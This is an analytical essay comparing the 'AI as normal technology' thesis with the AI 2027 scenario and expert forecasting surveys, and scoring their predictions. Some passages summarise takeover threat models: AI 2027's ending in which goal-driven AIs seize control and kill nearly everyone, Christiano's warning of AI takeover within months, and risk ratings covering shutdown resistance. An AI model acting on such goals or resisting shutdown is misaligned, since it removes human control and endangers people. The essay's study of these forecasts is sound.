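The design of steam-powered factories limited the early gains from electricity. In these factories, one large engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines therefore had to be placed along the shafts rather than in the order of the work. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but otherwise ran their factories as before.

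The large gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building. It also required giving workers more autonomy and changing how they were hired and trained. Manufacturers had to find the best arrangement by trial and error. On this analogy, a company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout.

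It is debatable how much of electricity's 40-year delay applies to AI. Power companies had to build generating stations and lines, and factory owners with sound buildings had good reason to wait until they wore out before replacing them. Software agents don't require a new factory. A company can give them to all its staff in an afternoon, and scrapping an outdated procedure costs much less than scrapping a building.

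The authors answer that organizations are slow to change even when no construction is involved. The publisher O'Reilly quotes a speaker who said that developers might one day write a business program on the spot for each team that needs one, instead of selling the same package to everyone. The speaker expected this change in what business software is to take decades and to depend little on how fast AI improves.

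Software engineering is the best test case because coding agents spread there unusually quickly. Narayanan says that agents speed up coding and debugging, but that these were only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, integrating and maintaining it. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a third of a job cannot make the whole job more than 1.5 times as fast. This would explain why a tool can spread quickly and still change output slowly. The limit would rise, though, if agents also took over testing and maintenance.

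Unlike electric motors, AI might also help with its own adoption. An agent can write the code that connects it to a company's old databases, turn staff habits into written instructions, or suggest a better procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor think this won't help much, because earlier waves of technology already sped up the easy parts of most work, and what remains is often slow for legal or political reasons. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that in legal services and science, competitors use the time they save to outdo one another, so society gains little.

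This reply is convincing for medicine, aviation and the courts, where somebody outside the company has to approve changes. It is much weaker for office work within a single company, where the obstacles are mostly technical or a matter of habit and a manager can decide to change things.

### Benchmarks, reliability and new models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in usefulness. In general, tasks that are easier to score are less like the work that defines a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to grade, such as preparing a filing for which there is no single correct answer.

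Narayanan's 2026 keynote added data on reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks, so that an employer can safely give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so that someone has to check everything. The agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined don't distinguish between these cases. The team measured how consistent agents are, how well they handle small changes, whether they detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Accuracy rose dramatically over about two years of new models from three leading companies, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

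The strongest counterexamples come from work in which passing the test is itself the useful result. A correct proof of an open problem is just as valuable to mathematicians if it came from a benchmark. Kapoor and Narayanan have also changed their view somewhat on long tasks. In May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system for $916. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized Google for not releasing the code or the thousands of lines of instructions. But they accepted that the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

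Because of the gap between capability and effect, they also think a single model release should change nobody's mind. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed many people. The authors called this strange because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a weak model doesn't support their view and a breakthrough the next day wouldn't count against it. They considered GPT-5 a success in another way, because it automatically chose when to use the slower reasoning models, which got more people to use them.

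The argument that AI is a normal technology is right about any one release, but it may not hold for a long run of strong releases. If models improve much faster than expected for years, either the effects also come faster or the delays between stages must grow longer.

### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. In their view, AI is one more tool, so the comparison that matters is between AI acting alone and people acting with AI.

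They expect people to win that comparison in most work, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Supervisors would use methods from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, limited access permissions and automatic shutoffs, because approving every action would waste the benefits of AI or turn into rubber-stamping. Narayanan has more recently compared this role to that of a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting.

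"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will keep paying for a human operator mostly because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulation can require human control where that incentive is too weak. Among self-driving companies, for example, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its license, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. But the essay also describes social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and market pressure arguably failed. It does not cover military AI.

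Research will probably be one of the harder cases for the prediction that people will stay in charge. In the keynote, Narayanan warned that automating peer review would give AI control over the direction of research, and observed that many in the field want to automate it. The prediction is therefore partly advice that people can ignore.

The journalist Derek Thompson raises a different objection, about speed. He finds that the thesis fits much of the evidence so far but not the dangers, because AI's abilities can surprise even its developers and some of them may help attackers. In a May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan said that slow diffusion limits the effects on jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. For that protection, they rely on defenders using AI too and on governments investing in resilience, which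 they say governments have been reluctant to do. This is a large concession on claim C, since misuse could disrupt institutions long before AI had any visible effect on output.

### AI research inside a few companies

Most of the barriers in the essay are weak or absent at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. The people who build the AI also use it, no regulator has to approve a new research method, and failed experiments mostly cost money. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though they still failed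 most tasks of one complex coding type.

The dispute with the AI 2027 scenario is mainly about whether this matters. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, was surprised that the essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A new medical treatment, for example, can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. They also wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

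By July 2026 the point in that footnote had become part of the main argument. Narayanan told the Seoul audience that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. This is in tension with the original claim that it doesn't matter how fast AI methods improve. Narayanan reconciled the two by distinguishing between self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, none of which implies any other. For example, even if a company automated its research next year, clinical trials would still take just as long.

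Narayanan also expected self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the result, such as making models faster, and to struggle with creativity. Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that mark great discoveries, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematicians can check a proof, so this result is consistent with the distinction between checkable and uncheckable work, but "nowhere close" looks like a poor judgment.

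The authors then tested AI on research that is harder to check. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, their team gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' human authors reviewed what the agents wrote. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reported that the agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day because of poor data and answered criticism by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use.

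Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, as the team acknowledges. However, a test with a numerical score had a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

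These results support the claim that people still direct AI research. They provide little evidence about its pace, because agents with poor judgment can still make researchers much faster if the researchers supply the judgment. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled under human direction is consistent with people directing the research and with agents speeding it up.

### Which claims have a date

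Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, since they think the outcome depends on choices that people haven't made yet. Some of their claims nevertheless have at least a rough date:

- **2027:** the world will look pretty much as it did in 2025. They gave this answer when the AI 2027 authors asked, without saying what would count as different.
- **The mid-2030s:** employment of human translators will stay roughly stable, a projection that Narayanan repeated in the keynote.
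- **The 2040s:** AI will have transformed the economy, gradually, over a couple of decades. An early break in output growth would refute the "gradually" long before then.

Other claims are testable but have no deadline. One, from the title of a June 2026 essay, is that AI won't replace software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor list that essay among their most important in *At a glance*. Two others are that AI will spread slowly in high-stakes uses and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

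They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are bold, but the authors limit what would count against them. They don't regard persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity as good evidence, since people often donate anyway. On forecasting, Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate predictions, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. The authors answered that human skill comes from training and tools, including AI. But if people may use the same AI they are compared with, the prediction becomes very hard to refute.

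Waiting until a particular date could not settle the rest of the argument. That includes the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, the advice to treat AI like other powerful technologies, and the causal framework, which the authors say many readers find almost tautological. To measure the present better, they planned in 2025 to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system that would report when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If agents pass such a threshold and the field still takes decades to change, the authors will have been right about the barriers.

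## The AI 2027 scenario and how it has scored

Narayanan and Kapoor attach few dates to their argument, but *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of rapid change, gives dates for almost everything it predicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain's AI takes over coding in March 2027 and the rest of AI research by August, and by December it is much better than the best people at every mental task.

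AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival until AIs with their own goals run everything, and in 2030 those AIs kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people stay in control. Readers had some reason to take the authors seriously, because a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips.

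### How coding leads to research

OpenBrain builds its models mainly to help with AI research. At first the models write code while people decide what to try. Once AI codes better than any person, OpenBrain uses it to build training exercises for skills the models still lack. The most important of these skills is research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. After the models gain that too, people can contribute little to the research.

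AI 2027 expresses the effect as a research multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-defined coding problems quickly but is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
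| January 2027 | Runs experiments almost as well as top experts, with below-average research taste | 3 |
| March 2027 | Codes better than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with high-level feedback from people | 10 |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any person | 50 |

The scenario includes bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times as fast. This speed multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which the authors treat as the source of about half of AI progress and which continues at its usual rate. A tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

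AI 2027 dates its later milestones by estimating how long people alone would need for each step, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. A step that would take people ten years takes about five months at an average multiplier of 25. The steps keep getting shorter only if the feedback condition holds.

Until the end of 2026, the scenario is fairly close to the modest-gains view. People direct the research, and the multiplier reaches 1.9. The authors considered this part much more reliable than the rest because they had mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, they thought events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 can therefore show whether the trends continued, but most of them provide little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion follows.

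### The most likely year and the median year

The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year, the one they thought most likely. Their median is the date by which they thought the chance was 50%, and a median can be much later than a mode. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, and 10% to each year after that, the modal year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and had moved to 2028 by publication. Most of the others had later medians. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying. Lifland similarly said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the project, that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting. He also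 said the team aimed to get the main points right and knew that many details were individually unlikely. For example, they gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop.

This makes the scenario awkward to score. Progress that matched it exactly would have been faster than its authors expected.

### Scoring the predictions

Kokotajlo's group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They used a pace-of-progress multiplier, which compares the speed of real progress with that in the scenario. A score of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

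SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, shows how harsh this measure can be. The best AI solved 72% of the problems when AI 2027 was written, and the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual result was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The forecast looks close if only the levels, 74.5% and 85%, are compared. But the predicted gain was 13 points and the actual gain was 2.5, so the score is about 0.19, assuming linear progress.

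The authors estimated that progress across all the numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months of progress the scenario placed between April 2025 and January 2027 would take 32 months, and its explosive year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

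The 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The authors averaged by category because the main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That seems the right choice, and it lowered their own score.

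Other scores depend on which forecast is used. The 80% time horizon for coding grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model in which AI takes over coding in March 2027. But the graph they originally published with the scenario contained an error and showed a steeper curve. The score against that curve is only 0.66.

The most disputed score, only 17%, is for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts, a newsletter that reviewed the scenario, considered this the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as predicted but from a lower starting point, because the authors had since decided that their estimate for early 2025 was too high. Suppose, for illustration, that the scenario had the research speed multiplier rising from 1.10 to 1.20, while the real one rose from 1.02 to 1.12. Both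 gained 0.10, but the real one ended only a fifth of the way from 1.10 to 1.20. Kokotajlo's explanation is fair, but it also means that the authors initially overestimated how useful AI was to researchers. Nobody outside the AI companies can observe the multiplier, so both the prediction and the grade are largely the authors' judgment.

By summer 2026 the authors were using a score of about 75%. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Some of the rise since February came from real progress, including revenue that had overtaken the scenario's. But they had also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the bad result on SWE-bench Verified. The February and August figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

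The descriptive predictions did better on the whole, though some described things that were already true in April 2025. The authors found that they had been broadly right to describe early AI agents as impressive in demonstrations, often unreliable, and slow to attract ordinary users. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. Their least accurate numerical prediction was for public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

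Authors who grade their own predictions can be too generous without meaning to, but so can outsiders. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario that autumn, with essentially every prediction for August met by the end of September. Yet even by the end of the year, models had not reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The AI 2027 authors did publish their predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so readers can recalculate the averages.

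### What 421 other forecasters expected of 2025

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, asked a larger group of 421 people similar questions about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, most respondents were junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

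Half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
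| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that models start with and 1 matches human experts, so the forecasters correctly expected AI to overtake the experts on these problems. Two of the starting scores were soon outdated, because OpenAI's o3 reached about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The organizers updated the figures several weeks into the survey, so some respondents were predicting a larger jump than others.

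The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. This is a good record for forecasts of steep rises over a single year, and the errors lean toward underestimating AI.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and resisting shutdown. Both ratings rose. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help in making such a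 weapon. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. Three outcomes are too few to judge how accurate the forecasters' probabilities were, and OpenAI itself rates the models it sells.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term view.

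Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland expected AGI around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, thought it was decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far benchmarks reflect real progress toward AGI. RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and have few interacting parts, unlike a research project with millions of lines of code and many experiments running at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quoted, observed that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

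In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the AI 2027 scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and found that the length of task AI could complete was growing much more slowly than in the scenario. Forecasters surveyed by AI Digest overestimated public concern about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

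Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a slower, messier process make much the same predictions until AI is close to full human ability. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would rule out any useful evidence before then. The research multiplier is the best place to look for such evidence, because it links better models to faster progress.

### How the authors' own dates moved

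The authors' forecasts moved later, then earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 they were December 2030 and January 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland attributed the first part of the move to corrections to their forecasting model and to a METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The rest came from a new model they released in December 2025. Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old modal year with the new median.

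The new model forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. These are the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave it a 50% chance:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

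Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo now thought it doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. With a four-month doubling time, that lower estimate alone brings the date forward by about six months.

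In August they added a method based on the labor uplift in coding. They assumed that the uplift minus 1, the extra work done thanks to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The extra work must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Doubling every three and a half months would give November 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured among programmers, would give May 2029.

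Kokotajlo's estimates based on time horizon, labor uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, which made the forecast seem somewhat more trustworthy. But he had chosen the inputs to all three methods, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views. The ranges were also very wide. Lifland's forecast, for example, left a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070.

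### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's November report on Anthropic surprised the AI 2027 authors, who took it to show a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, with AI making progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, according to thezvi.

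Lifland and colleagues estimated that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's multiplier of 1.9 by the end of 2026 applies only to algorithms. If computing power supplies the other half of AI progress at its normal rate, overall progress is only about 1.45 times as fast as normal, well below 1.7.

All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI so good that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than lose the AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

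They tried several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these relied on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. They also returned to their own model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. Futures that also matched a smaller acceleration in May 2026 gave a later date. This method assumes that the model was right and that one of its unlikely futures had occurred. A result with a probability below 4% could equally mean that the model is wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. They looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

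Since August, the authors have forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that won't prove the forecast wrong, and it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the slowdown.

Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, went further. Speaking in a personal capacity, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In an interview with Patel, he said AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

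Mother Jones called the six-month warning an outlier even among people who worry about extinction, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years. The people giving these warnings know each other well and rely on much of the same evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also expresses alarm in the article, is married to Christiano. Cotra has some track record as a forecaster, having placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. But that survey tested predictions of benchmark scores, risk ratings, revenue and public concern one year ahead, and skill at those may not carry over to predicting a takeover.

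Zvi Mowshowitz agreed on his blog, thezvi, that forecasts should move earlier, but worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The timing of progress that feeds on itself is hard to predict, because a small difference in how fast it accelerates can move a milestone by years. Even so, if nobody slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

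## What experts, forecasters and the public expected, and how they scored

Only a small group shares the alarm expressed in AI 2027. Respondents to wider surveys expect human-level AI to arrive later and have milder effects, which is closer to the modest-gains view. Some of their forecasts can now be checked, and most of those about AI's abilities were too low.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

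The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the first results, LEAP aims to find out what experts and the public believe about AI, and why, so panelists give numerical forecasts and explain them. The institute calls the surveys monthly, although the first eight took about eleven months.

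At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About a quarter of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population.

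LEAP found little sign that economists are skeptical about AI or that company staff are enthusiastic, though people often assume both. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Individual experts disagree far more than the groups do. For example, the top quarter of experts estimated that AI-discovered drugs would account for 50% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter estimated 10%.

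In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued. Institutions could probably absorb a slowdown of that size. Leaders of AI companies forecast much more drastic change. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and in May he said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years.

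### What the 23% for rapid progress means

LEAP's panelists were answering a different question when they gave the 23% figure that people often quote as experts' estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

They first read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. But it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, so scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The moderate scenario lies in between. All three describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

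Panelists then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. These are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. For example, an election forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

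Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and that 10% would choose it if progress wasn't. If this expert believed that the chance of rapid progress was 16%, they would answer 23%. If the two shares were 70% and 5%, an answer of 23% would imply a chance of about 28%.

Critics pointed this out in November 2025. They also noticed that the institute had left out the words "best matching" when it reported the result. By early December the institute had corrected both errors. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

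Correcting the description did not change the answers people had already given. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the three-and-a-half-page question, and others probably did too. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of vote shares and probabilities. It is only a rough sign that experts in 2025 thought rapid progress was unlikely but well worth considering.

The institute chose the odd wording so that it could score the forecasts. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. That is sensible, though a second question about the plain probability would have removed the ambiguity.

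Critics also objected that the slow scenario already requires a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so panelists who expected AI to stall had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the scenario describes, and that some panelists thought the scenario had already arrived. The slow scenario is the closest of the three to the modest-gains view, but the 28% is a poor measure of support for that view because people could choose the scenario for such different reasons. AI has since gone beyond the slow scenario in mathematics by solving difficult open problems.

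### Wave 4: AI research

In Wave 4, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI research and its effects on technology companies. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts expected much more computing power but slow gains in the hardest programming. The median expert thought the capacity of the largest data centers would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. The median expert also thought the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of tough programming problems, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

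The same experts expected hiring of beginners to recover little. At the 15 top technology companies, about 7% of new hires had a year or less of experience, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040. Some experts blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy.

The institute designed Wave 4 around the idea that AI might improve itself and cause an explosion of capabilities. But the published highlights include no forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research, so they don't show whether experts expect the feedback condition to hold.

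### Wave 8: expected impact and AGI dates

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists rate that impact on a scale by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture is level 9 (a "technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans is level 10. The table gives the main results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

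| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

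The first two rows cover people who answered both times. The average rose in every group, but 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Superforecasters moved most. Their most common choice for the likeliest outcome changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. That still falls within what Narayanan and Kapoor call normal, since they put electricity in the same class.

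The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If the panelists do agree by then, the median date for AGI is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. News reports and readers tend to leave out this condition and shorten the result to "experts expect AGI in 2050".

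The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation treats the separate medians as if they came from one person. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Both groups answered before most of the year's results in mathematics and before METR's November report on Anthropic, so they may well give earlier dates now.

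In Wave 9, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, including one that AI directly causes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

### What published AI researchers expect

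AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and keeps most of its questions the same. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the project emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

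The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Unlike LEAP's definition of AGI, this includes physical tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi called it a very high bar. The survey asked respondents to consider whether it would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it. The table shows the year by which their combined forecast reached 50%.

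| Survey | Respondents | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

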